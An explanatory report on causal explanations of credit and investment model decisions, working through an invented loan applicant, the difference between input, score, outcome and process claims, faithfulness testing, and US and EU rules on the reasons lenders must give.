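# Causal explanations of financial model decisions: what they claim and how they can be validated

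## Financial models, explanations and interventions

Banks, insurers and investors use models to estimate what they cannot yet observe, such as whether a borrower will default or how a share will perform next month. A causal explanation of a model's decision is a claim that a particular factor made the difference, for example that a bank refused a loan because the applicant's card balances were high, or that a fund sold because bond yields rose. Demand for such explanations has grown as models have become harder to understand. An analyst can see how a linear regression works by reading its weights, but cannot do the same for several hundred combined decision trees or a neural network with billions of parameters.

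In *Managing explanations*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) found that authorities have no agreed definition of an explanation. US bank regulators mean an account of how a system turns inputs into outputs, while the OECD's principles concern what an affected person can understand. An explanation can satisfy either one without stating what would have happened if something had been different, which is usually what a reader who reads "because" as a causal claim wants to know.

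### Three decisions and the people who ask about them

In consumer lending, a model scores each application, and the lender refuses applicants on the wrong side of a cut-off. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents a toolkit of explanation methods, describes an imaginary applicant, Bob, who wants to know why the lender turned him down and what he could do to be approved later. He will act on the explanation, perhaps by spending a year paying down a credit card. In the same example, a loan officer wants to check that the model's recommendation for one applicant is justified, and an executive cares mostly about the model's general behaviour.

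Validators are also concerned with that general behaviour. They are specialists who test a bank's models and are independent enough to object to them. In the United States, their current reference is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators and mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under this guidance, validators assess whether a model's design is sound, compare its outputs with later outcomes, and watch for deterioration. When the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, measures of interpretability serve as a practical substitute in assessing its design. A validator who learns that a score relies on a suspect input can ask for the model to be rebuilt or limit its use.

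Supervisors, the officials who oversee banks, need enough of an explanation to judge whether a model's outputs are appropriate and to hold the firm accountable for them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate customers with local explanations, which concern one output, and developers, validators and regulators with global ones, which describe a model's overall behaviour. According to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), finance professionals typically want an explanation they can put in a file note or use to answer a regulator's question, and have little need for the full mechanics of a neural network.

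At investment firms, a model forecasts a return and a portfolio manager buys or sells on the forecast. *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), published by the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, comes with a worked case that tests a model built from many decision trees, using 100 months of data on style factors (returns common to shares with a particular trait, such as a low valuation). According to the report, traders and portfolio managers want quick visual breakdowns of why the portfolio's exposures have shifted. The manager uses the explanation to decide how much to invest. For example, if a forecast depends on falling bond yields and she expects yields to rise, she can cut the position.

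Most recently, language models have been used to read a file and recommend what to do with it. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at the Austrian bank Erste Bank, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The system extracts rules from the bank's corporate lending policy, then checks a loan application against one rule at a time and returns a verdict with a written justification for each. It made 396 checks across 11 real applications and 36 rules. It judged 290 compliant and flagged the rest as policy exceptions, breaches, missing information or cases needing human review. It correctly marked 11 of 13 exceptions the bank already knew about. In one of the two misses, the model recognised that the exception applied but gave the verdict "compliant" because the application had already disclosed it.

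Someone who saw only the verdict in that case would have misjudged what went wrong, so the written reason was useful. But the model produced that reason alongside its verdict, and the evaluation checked whether the findings were correct, not whether the reason describes how the model reached them. A further difficulty is that language models choose each word partly at random, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, so the same file can yield different outputs on different runs. The Federal Reserve guidance excludes generative AI from its scope and leaves it to a bank's own risk management to determine the controls.

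### Observation and intervention

A lender's records show which borrowers defaulted and the terms of their loans. Suppose that half of the borrowers are financially fragile and half are secure. At a high interest rate, 30% of the fragile borrowers and 10% of the secure ones default, compared with 26% and 6% at a low rate, so the high rate adds 4 percentage points in either group. But the lender can identify fragile borrowers fairly well, and it charges the high rate to 80% of them and to only 20% of the secure borrowers. In its records, 26% of borrowers at the high rate and 10% of those at the low rate will have defaulted, a gap of 16 points. If the lender charged everybody the high rate, 20% would default, and if it charged everybody the low rate, 16% would. The rate itself therefore accounts for 4 points of the gap, and the other 12 come from which borrowers were charged which rate.

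Reading the gap off the records is observation. Charging everybody one rate is an intervention: somebody sets a quantity to a chosen value from outside, whatever value it would otherwise have had. Fragility is a confounder in this example, a common cause of two variables (here the rate and default) that makes them move together even if neither affects the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps the two operations apart. E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, and E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average of Y when someone sets X to x. If Z stands for the borrower's group and is the only confounder, the difference fits on one line:

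E[Y | X = x] = Σ_z E[Y | x, z] P(z | x), whereas E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | x, z] P(z).

The default rates within each group are the same on both sides, and only the weights differ. Among borrowers observed at the high rate, 80% are fragile, compared with 50% when the lender imposes that rate on everyone. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make the general point in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that learning the value of X also changes what one should expect of everything correlated with X, while setting X by hand breaks that link.

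*The Causal Learning of Retail Delinquency* (2020), a study of online consumer credit, notes that lenders' algorithms set loan amounts and interest rates from many of the same borrower features that go into the risk assessment. To learn the effect of the terms themselves, a lender has to set them independently of those features. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a Mexican bank randomly assigned 144,000 existing cardholders to annual interest rates of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45%, and to minimum monthly payments of 5% or 10%, for 26 months. Cutting the rate from 45% to 15% lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, against a base of 19%. Regulators at the Mexican central bank had predicted a fall of 8.6 points on average. The cut had no effect on default among the newest borrowers.

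A loan's interest rate can affect repayment both by changing who borrows and by changing how borrowers repay. Randomising the offered rate alone does not separate these effects, because people choose whether to borrow at that rate. Karlan and Zinman (2009) separated them in *Observing Unobservables*, using 58,000 mailed loan offers in South Africa. They randomised the rate in the letter and then the rate in the contract, which borrowers learned only after accepting the first. Comparing borrowers who accepted the same offered rate but received different contract rates shows how the rate affects repayment, while comparing borrowers with the same contract rate who had accepted different offers shows how a higher offered rate changes who borrows.

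Researchers cannot randomly assign some interventions, such as job loss. To estimate its effect on default, Castellanos and colleagues matched the cardholders to social security records and studied job losses at employers that were shrinking their workforces, reasoning that such losses have little to do with the individual worker. Losing a job raised the probability of default by 7.6 percentage points over the next 18 months, about seven times the effect of the 30-point rate change over the same period. This result depends on the assumption that mass layoffs affect workers regardless of how likely they already were to default.

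Often the confounder is not in the data. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) studies personal loans at CommBank, an Australian bank. The bank can see whether an applicant defaults only if it approves the loan and the applicant takes it. Some applicants decline because a competitor has offered them credit. If those people are also less likely to default, the default rate on the bank's loans overstates the risk of its applicants, and the bank's records contain no variable that an analyst could use to correct for this.

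### Causal graphs, structural causal models and counterfactuals

A causal graph is a drawing of such assumptions. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) includes one for a loan decision with five points: gender, age, the repayment period, the applicant's remaining attributes, and the decision. In this graph, gender and age account for all the confounding between repayment period and decision. An analyst who accepts the graph can therefore apply the weighted sum above to historical records, with gender and age as Z, to compute the effect of setting everyone's repayment period to 24 months.

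The position of a variable in the graph matters because a feature can predict an outcome without causing it. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) built small artificial datasets from five graphs and compared each feature's true causal effect with the importance that a standard attribution method gave it. A feature that was a consequence of the outcome received high importance but had no effect on it. The paper's variables are abstract, but a lending equivalent would be calls from a debt collector, which predict default very well because they follow it. Blocking the calls would not prevent defaults. The opposite error, low importance for a feature with a real effect, also occurred. For example, if job loss leads to default only through lost income, a model that already has the applicant's income gains little from knowing about the job. The attribution will be low, although preventing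 the job loss would prevent defaults.

A causal graph shows which variables affect which, but not by how much. A structural causal model adds the amounts, with one equation for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. It also includes a probability distribution for those background factors. If the graph has no cycles, the background factors determine every other variable. To intervene on a variable, one replaces its equation with a constant and solves the remaining equations again. One must be clear about which variable is being changed. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the inputs the algorithm receives. This distinction matters because changing the income entered on an application does not change the applicant's actual income.

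All this depends on having the right equations. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) applies a structural causal model to credit scoring and assumes causal sufficiency, meaning that no hidden common cause links the variables. The CommBank applicants with rival offers give reason to doubt this assumption in loan data.

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. Galhotra and colleagues contrast two questions about the repayment period. "What share of applicants would be approved if all of them chose 24 months?" concerns an intervention on the whole population. "What share of those refused would have been approved had they chosen 24 months?" is counterfactual, because the refusals are evidence about those applicants that the answer has to use. With a full structural causal model, the calculation takes three steps: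 infer the background factors from what was observed, replace the equation of the variable to be changed, and solve for the outcome with the inferred factors held fixed. Lenders rarely know the equations, so in practice the answer is an estimated probability or a range. For one refused applicant in a German credit dataset, Galhotra and colleagues estimated a 28% chance of approval had the stated purpose of the loan been furniture.

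### An invented applicant

Since nobody knows the true equations of real borrowers, it helps to have a case in which they are known by construction. Take a population of applicants with two recorded features. Income, X1, is on a scale where the average is 0 and the variance is 1. Utilisation, X2, is the share of available card credit that a person is using, also measured from its average. An expense shock u, such as a medical bill, has average 0 and variance 0.64, is independent of income, and does not appear in the lender's data. The equations are:

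- utilisation: X2 = −0.6 X1 + u
- true risk: R = 50(−0.6 X1 + u)
- the model's score: S = 50 X2

Risk and score are index numbers with an average of 0, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 50. The applicant has an income of X1 = −1, well below average, and a shock of u = 0.9. Her utilisation is therefore 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 and her score is 75, so the lender refuses her.

The three counterfactual steps show what the applicant's utilisation would have been on an average income. Her recorded figures imply a shock of u = 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. Setting X1 to 0 and keeping that shock gives a utilisation of 0.9. If the whole population had average income, mean utilisation would be 0, but hers would still be well above that because she would still have her bill.

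The score equals the true risk for every applicant, because the expression in brackets in the risk equation is exactly what determines utilisation. A validator who compared scores with outcomes would find no error in a sample of any size. Yet utilisation, X2, does not appear in the risk equation. Low income and unexpected expenses increase both card use and the risk of default, but card use itself has no effect on that risk. Among applicants with a utilisation of 1.5, the average risk is 75, so E[R | X2 = 1.5] = 75. Setting everyone's utilisation to 1.5 would not change their income or expenses, and the average risk would stay at zero, so E[R | do(X2 = 1.5)] = 0. Telling this applicant that the lender refused her because of her utilisation may therefore be correct about her score, even though her utilisation does not affect her risk.

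Real card debt probably does affect default. In the Mexican experiment, doubling the minimum payment raised default by 0.8 percentage points while it lasted and lowered it by 1 point afterwards. Castellanos and colleagues tentatively attribute the later fall to borrowers having reduced their debt. The invented case sets the effect of debt on default to zero, so that debt predicts default without causing it.

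## Four causal claims an explanation can make

Suppose the lender tells the invented applicant that it refused her because her income is low. Her income is low, and it is one of the two causes of her risk. But the model uses only her utilisation, so changing the income on her form would not change her score. The lender's explanation could be true or false, depending on what it meant by "because".

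A causal explanation of a model's decision can make four kinds of claim. An input claim is that changing one entry given to the model, with the others fixed, changes its output. A score claim is that a real change in a person's circumstances, together with its side effects, would change the output. An outcome claim is that a real change would alter the actual outcome the model predicts, such as default. A process claim is that the stated reason describes the computation that produced the decision. In the table, f is the model as a function of its entries. For the invented lender, f(x1, x2) = 50 x2.

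| Claim | Quantity it asserts | Who needs it | Intervention that tests it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | f with one entry changed, minus f with the original entries | An applicant checking her file for errors; a developer or validator looking for faults | Edit the entry and run the model again | The output stays the same, or moves by a different amount |
| Score | The person's score after a real change, minus her score without it, with her other features free to respond | A refused applicant planning to reapply | Change the circumstance, collect fresh data and score her with the same model | The score is what it would have been without the change |
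| Outcome | The average outcome when somebody sets X to one value, minus the average when somebody sets it to another | A lender setting terms; a regulator; an investor | Change X for randomly chosen people and compare what happens to them | Both groups fare alike |
| Process | The change in output when somebody alters a named step of the computation and leaves the rest alone | A validator; an investigator looking for hidden use of a forbidden trait | Alter that step inside the program and let the rest run | The program has no such step, or altering it changes nothing |

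The columns matter because the tests differ greatly in the time and access they require. Editing an entry takes seconds, while testing an outcome claim can take years. Testing a process claim requires access to the inside of the program, which an applicant never has and a bank may not have if it bought the model from another company.

### Entries and circumstances

If the lender changes the applicant's income entry from −1 to 0, her score stays at 75. If it changes her utilisation entry from 1.5 to 0.9, the score falls to 45, and she clears the cut-off of 50. She would want to know this if the credit bureau had recorded a balance she does not owe.

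An input can matter for some applicants and not for others. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines an input as influential if there is at least one combination of the other inputs for which changing that input alone changes the output. Income doesn't meet even this weak condition here. In a more complicated model it might, but an explanation that cited income could still be wrong about the person who received it.

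For a population, Janzing and colleagues set the chosen entry to a fixed value and average over the other entries as they naturally occur:

E[f | do(X1 = x1)] = E[f(x1, X2)].

The only causal fact this formula relies on is that a program's inputs cause its output, so an analyst can test an input claim without knowing what makes people borrow or default. This helps with a disagreement about feature attributions, the numbers that divide a model's output among its inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, warns that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference population, and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Janzing and colleagues argue that an attribution built on the formula above is already causal. That is true of the program's inputs, but the survey's warning applies when somebody reads the same numbers as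 effects of income or debt in the world.

Now suppose the applicant's income actually rises to the average while her medical bill stays the same. Her utilisation falls to 0.9, as calculated earlier, and her score falls to 45. "Because your income is low" is therefore false as an input claim but true as a score claim. The lender needs the equation that links income to utilisation to predict this change. It can score her again after her income rises, but a lower score would be weak evidence by itself because she may also have paid off the bill.

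Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that disputes about explanation persist because researchers leave the underlying causal model unstated. The paper sorts questions into three categories. Questions about the data need a causal model of the world, and questions about how a predictive model works need a causal model of the program. The third category covers particular decisions, such as "How can I change my loan rejection?" This category is too broad for a lender's purposes because it includes both the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse a decision and the actions a person might take, which give opposite answers for this applicant's income.

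### The score and what it predicts

The applicant could also move part of her card balance to a debt that no credit bureau records, such as a loan from a relative. Her utilisation would fall to 0.9 and her score to 45, just as when her income rose. The income rise lowered her true risk to 50(0 + 0.9) = 45, but the transfer leaves it at 75 because her income and medical bill are unchanged. If the lender then approves her, it will lend to someone whose risk is well above its limit.

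*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a change in the decision, from improvement, a change in the underlying state. An action that brings acceptance without improvement games the predictor. For example, if a system predicts from symptoms whether hospital visitors have Covid, cough drops may change its prediction, but they do not cure anyone. The paper illustrates the difference with three causal graphs. The first has arrows only from the features to the prediction, the second adds arrows between the features, and the third also includes the real outcome. These correspond to the input, score and outcome claims, and each graph requires more knowledge than the one before.

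An applicant who only wants the loan may not care whether she has improved, but the lender does, and she may care later. König and colleagues point out that a lender which guarantees approval for a change that affects only the prediction commits itself to misclassifying people, while one that gives no guarantee may replace the model before she has finished making the change. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes how the model becomes less accurate as people act on advice that changes only their predictions, so the lender has to keep redesigning it. Most methods for generating recourse, meaning actions by which a refused applicant could obtain a favourable decision, target only the prediction.

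Some explanations do not have to support advice. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) distinguishes auditing a model from giving recourse. König and colleagues add that an explanation meant for contesting a decision must describe the model accurately, including any bad reasons for its decisions. If the lender's model relies on card balances that do not affect risk, somebody who wants to challenge the model needs to know that it does.

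Flaxman and colleagues put the outcome claim on a common scale for all features. With each feature measured in standard deviations from its average, they take

τ = (E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)]) / (standard deviation of Y).

In the invented population, risk has a standard deviation of 50. Setting everyone's income to +1 gives an average risk of −30, and setting it to −1 gives +30, so τ for income is −60/50 = −1.2. τ for utilisation is 0, although utilisation is a better predictor than income.

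The lender could not have found this out from its records, however many it had. Suppose the true equation for risk had been R = 50 X2, so that card debt did cause default. Every borrower would have had the same income, utilisation and risk as before, but τ for utilisation would have been 2, and moving the balance would have lowered the applicant's risk to 45. To tell which equation is true, the lender has to use outside knowledge or run an experiment, as the Mexican bank did when it randomised its minimum payments.

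Flaxman and colleagues estimate τ with a neural network trained on artificial datasets whose equations they know. On new artificial datasets with linear effects, its estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true values. The correlation fell to 0.74 when the data had hidden confounders. They also show that when several sets of equations fit the records equally well, the estimate tends towards an average of their effects, weighted by how common each set was in training. If the two versions of the lender's world had been equally common in training, the estimate for utilisation would be near 1, which is wrong in both versions.

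### Two programs with the same output

The lender could be running either of two programs. The direct program multiplies utilisation by 50. The two-step program first computes a quantity its designers call financial stress, F = X2 − X1, which is high for people with heavy card use and low income. It then computes the score as S = 50(F + X1).

For the applicant, F is 1.5 − (−1) = 2.5 and the score is 50(2.5 − 1) = 75. If the lender changes her utilisation entry to 0.9, F falls to 1.9 and the score to 45. If it changes only her income entry, to 0, F falls to 1.5, but the second step adds back what the first removed, so the score stays at 75. Income cancels out in this way whatever the entries are, because 50((x2 − x1) + x1) = 50 x2. A test that submits applications and reads the scores will therefore give identical results on the two programs, however many applications it uses.

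Even so, the statement "the program assessed her financial stress and scored her on it" is true of the two-step program and false of the direct one. In the two-step program, holding her income entry at −1 and lowering F from 2.5 to 1.9 reduces the score from 75 to 45. This intervention is impossible in the direct program because it has no F.

Some attribution methods cannot, even in principle, distinguish between programs that compute the same function. Janzing and colleagues list a property called implementation invariance, which requires such programs to receive the same attributions. This is reasonable for an input claim, but a process claim needs evidence about which program is running, and these attributions provide none.

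The difference can be serious when the hidden quantity stands for something a lender may not use. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that infers race from zip codes and favours applicants from white areas. To mask the pattern, it also makes offers to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably not accept. They construct the case so that race and the decision are no longer associated. They then prove that no definition of using a trait through a proxy can satisfy four natural conditions if it looks only at the function from inputs to outputs. The conditions are that:

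- a model with the trait as an influential input uses the trait;
- replacing the trait with an exact reconstruction from the other inputs does not stop the model using it;
- adding or removing an input with no effect makes no difference;
- a model whose inputs are all independent of the trait does not use it.

A small example produces the conflict. Let Z be the trait, coded 0 or 1, let U be a coin toss independent of it, and let W be 1 when Z and U differ and 0 otherwise. A model reads all three and outputs 1 when Z and W differ. Changing Z alone flips the output, so the model uses Z. If we replace Z with its reconstruction from W and U, the model should still count as using the trait, but its output is now U. W no longer has any effect, so we can remove it. The remaining model reads only a coin toss and therefore cannot be using the trait. The companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven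 Systems* (2017), gives the full proof.

Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by defining proxy use on the text of the program, which they split into an intermediate computation and the remainder. The program uses a proxy if the intermediate result is strongly associated with the trait and also affects the output. To measure that effect, they replace a person's intermediate result with that of another randomly chosen person and count how often the decision changes. People must still judge whether a particular proxy is acceptable. Because the definition depends on the program's text, a programmer who simplified (x2 − x1) + x1 to x2 would remove every trace of financial stress without changing any decisions. The detection method assumes that the lender is not trying to evade it.

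An applicant who only wants to know how to get a loan can ignore the difference between the two programs, because the same changes would get her approved under either. The difference matters if she wants to know whether the lender used a factor it should not have, and US rules require the reasons in a refusal notice to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. It matters to a validator once somebody changes the system around the model. Suppose the bank begins to store each customer's stress figure and update it once a year. If the applicant's income rises to the average before the next update, her score should drop to 45, but the two-step program would add her new income to her old stress figure and return 50(2.5 + 0) = 125. The bank could not have predicted this error by testing the original program's inputs and outputs.

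### Faithfulness to a stated set of interventions

Researchers usually describe a good account of a model's behaviour as faithful. In the common informal definition, from the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. This leaves open what would count as a mismatch. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report from the company Guide Labs, give a definition that someone can check. An explanation is faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ if, for every intervention in the family,

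|observed change in output − change predicted from the explanation| ≤ ξ.

They add that the interventions must be of a kind the model's training prepared it for.

A claim that an explanation is faithful is incomplete unless it specifies the family of changes it covers. Suppose an explanation divides the applicant's score into 75 points from utilisation and 0 from income, relative to a person with average values of both. If the family consists of replacing either entry, or both, with the average, the explanation correctly predicts a fall of 75 points whenever utilisation changes and no fall when only income does. It is then faithful with a tolerance of zero. If the family instead consists of real changes in her income, the explanation predicts no effect from a rise to the average, but the score falls by 30 points. The explanation is now wrong by 30 points, although neither it nor the model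 has changed.

The tolerance also needs a justification. The applicant is 25 points from the cut-off, so a tolerance of 30 would accept explanations that are wrong about whether she would have been approved.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, reach a similar conclusion from the many published measures of faithfulness, some of which rank the same explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a lender adds 10 points if an applicant has a missed payment or a court judgment, with no extra penalty for having both, and 3 points for a short credit history. An applicant with all three factors gets 13 points. We can test whether the score depends on a factor by removing it. Removing the missed payment changes nothing, because the judgment still adds 10 points, while removing the short history takes off 3,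 so by this test the short history is the better explanation. We can also test whether a factor is enough to support the score by keeping it and removing the others. The missed payment alone gives 10 points and the short history alone gives 3, so by this test the missed payment is the better explanation.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a shared but incompletely specified requirement, and that how an explanation is used must determine what it asserts. Their framework covers only tests that compare a fixed model's scores at different inputs, so it cannot test a process claim. The two lending programs would both pass or both fail every such test. Explanations of language models require even more specification because these models produce an answer in many steps. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) asks analysts to state, among other things,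 which model score they are explaining, what they hold fixed, and which parts of the prompt or of the text already generated can receive credit.

The condition about training deserves some caution. Madsen and colleagues build language models to satisfy it and say that ordinary training does not guarantee it, so the condition favors their models. It makes sense when an edit creates an applicant unlike any in the data and the analyst wants to know how the model treats realistic cases. But if a clerk mistypes an income and creates an impossible applicant, the model will still score that applicant, and an input claim about the score is still true or false.

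Faithfulness does not cover the outcome claim, whichever family is chosen. Its definition compares an explanation with the model's output, so an explanation could predict every score correctly, under both edits and real changes, and still mislead the applicant about her chance of default.

### Plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. "Your income is too low" would satisfy most loan officers, but it misdescribes what the model does with the income entry. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. Asking readers whether a reason sounds right can't do this, since they would give the same answer if the lender replaced the model.

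The two properties are especially easy to confuse when a language model writes the reasons. The justifications in the Erste Bank prototype look like process claims, and readers can easily accept a fluent one as such. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites research in which people often found a language model's explanations persuasive even when its prediction was wrong. It adds that an explanation may also faithfully report the reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

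Making explanations more plausible does not reliably make them more faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares ways of training models to base their predictions on the evidence people think relevant. Some raised both plausibility and a measure of fidelity to the model, but they raised fidelity less consistently. Another made models more robust to misleading shortcuts in the data but lowered fidelity. According to the paper, high fidelity shows only that an explanation captures how the model currently decides, not that the model decides well. If a lender's model raised the scores of people who applied at night, a faithful explanation would have to mention the hour, even if the loan officer found that implausible.

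## What credit and banking rules require of a stated reason

In 1976, the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give refused applicants reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, applies this requirement to any adverse action, which includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, its adverse action notice must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Some lenders now use feature attributions to find those reasons, so it matters which of the four causal claims the rules require the attributions to support.

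### Factors actually considered or scored

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, publishes an official interpretation of Regulation B. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires that a lender's stated reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors in that system. It may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, even if the applicant would not see how that factor, such as the age of a car, relates to repayment. The lender can choose how many reasons to give, although the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

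The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had not lived at the address long enough.

In the invented example, the lender would break the rule by giving "income" as its reason, because the model does not score income. The score claim would still be true, since a higher income would have lowered her score. "Utilisation" would comply, even though it is false as an outcome claim because card use has no effect on risk in that example.

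The comment on choosing reasons supports the same reading. It describes two acceptable methods, both suited to a traditional scorecard, in which each factor earns a number of points and the total decides the application. For each factor, the lender calculates

shortfall = average points on this factor in a comparison group − the applicant's points on it,

and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The comparison group is either everybody who applied or only those whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may use either group, although they can put the factors in a different order.

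On a scorecard, a factor's shortfall is exactly how much the applicant's total would rise if her points on that factor rose to the group average and her other points stayed the same. This is an input claim, and the calculation uses no information about what happens when people's circumstances change or about who defaults. In the invented example, higher scores are worse, so the lender would measure an excess instead. Utilisation gives the applicant 75 points, compared with about 50 for people at the cut-off and an average of 0 for all applicants. Both methods select utilisation, the only factor the model scores.

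A lender may also use any other method that gives results "substantially similar" to one of these two. That condition is hard to apply to a model made of several hundred decision trees, because no factor has points of its own to average. The lender first has to decide how to divide the score among the factors, and the comment provides no method for doing so.

Other comments require the notice to reflect the lender's decision process to a limited extent. The reasons must come from the part of the procedure that produced the refusal, so the lender has to know which part that was. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer then refuses her after reviewing her employment record, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score also used her employment. If her score falls in a grey band and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages.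 If a rule rejects everyone with a past bankruptcy, the lender must name the bankruptcy.

The comments do not extend this requirement to the steps inside a scoring model. The two-step program described earlier reads the applicant's income and then cancels its effect. People could disagree about whether that program "considered" income, but income was not a principal reason for the refusal, so the lender would not have to list it.

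A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers credit scores based on consumer reports. A lender that uses such a score to refuse somebody must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries about the person. The statute requires these factors to be listed in order of their effect on the score (Federal Register, 2024), so the disclosure is a ranked input claim about the score. The lender's decision may have depended on other things, and the CFPB does not accept the key factors as a substitute for the lender's reasons for the refusal.

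### What the CFPB withdrew and what it kept

From 2022 to 2025, the CFPB also had guidance in place on how the notice rules apply to machine learning. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is not a defense. A footnote added that explanations produced after the fact only approximate the model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

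In a second circular, released in September 2023, the CFPB said that lenders could not pick the closest item from the checklist of common reasons in its sample forms if that item did not describe the factor they had used. The Federal Register text gives the example of an algorithm that refuses somebody credit because of her profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably not be a lawful reason, even if the lender used profession as an indicator of future earnings. The CFPB wanted the lender to name the factor the model used, whatever the lender's theory of why that factor predicts default. If a lender cut somebody's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would need to give details such as the type of shop.

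The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements on lenders, so the legal duty to give accurate reasons remains. But the withdrawal removed the explicit statement that a lender must be able to validate an approximate explanation, which leaves lenders with less official guidance on checking whether their reasons are accurate. The comments that remain require accurate reasons but do not set a test for attributions of a complex model.

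The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, in a rule it published on 22 April 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and made three main changes. It removed liability for disparate impact (practices that are neutral on their face but harm a protected group), narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The National Law Review's account lists the same three changes. Neither account mentions a change to the notice duty, and the official comments on reasons are still in place.

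The new rule does change how an explanation can be used. The National Law Review quotes a new comment under which a neutral criterion that stands in for a protected trait is unlawful only if someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on that trait. Datta and colleagues' method can find computations within a program that are closely associated with race and affect its decisions. Under Regulation B as amended, an investigator with such a finding would also need evidence of what the people who built or used the model intended. The NCLC, a consumer-law organisation, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule severely weakens the CFPB's enforcement of fair lending.

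### What bank supervisors expect

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced its 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. SR 26-2 does not require a bank to give anyone a reason for a decision. Its options for assessing a model's design, or "conceptual soundness", include measures of interpretability and comparison with other models. It does not name a measure or state how accurate one must be.

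The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. A validator who wants the bank to test its attributions can cite the guidance as good practice but not as an obligation.

Regulation B covers some decisions that the guidance does not. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory, which excludes fixed rules not based on such theory. For example, the guidance usually would not cover a rule that rejects everyone with a past bankruptcy, but Regulation B still requires the lender to tell the applicant that the bankruptcy was the reason.

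The gap is more serious for generative AI. If a bank denies credit to a consumer on a language model's recommendation, it must give her accurate reasons, but the guidance on validation does not cover the model that produced them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In the same bulletin, the OCC rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

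### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

Three EU provisions give individuals a right to an explanation that can apply to a credit decision. They are in the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); the 2023 directive on consumer credit; and the AI Act. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) quotes the last two.

| Provision | Decisions it covers | What the lender or scoring company must explain | Position in October 2026 |
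|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Decisions made solely by automated processing that significantly affect a person | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences for the person | In force |
| Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8)(a) | Creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | Due to apply from 20 November 2026 |
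| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on a high-risk AI system that significantly affect a person, in a way the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The high-risk rules for credit assessment apply from 2 December 2027 |

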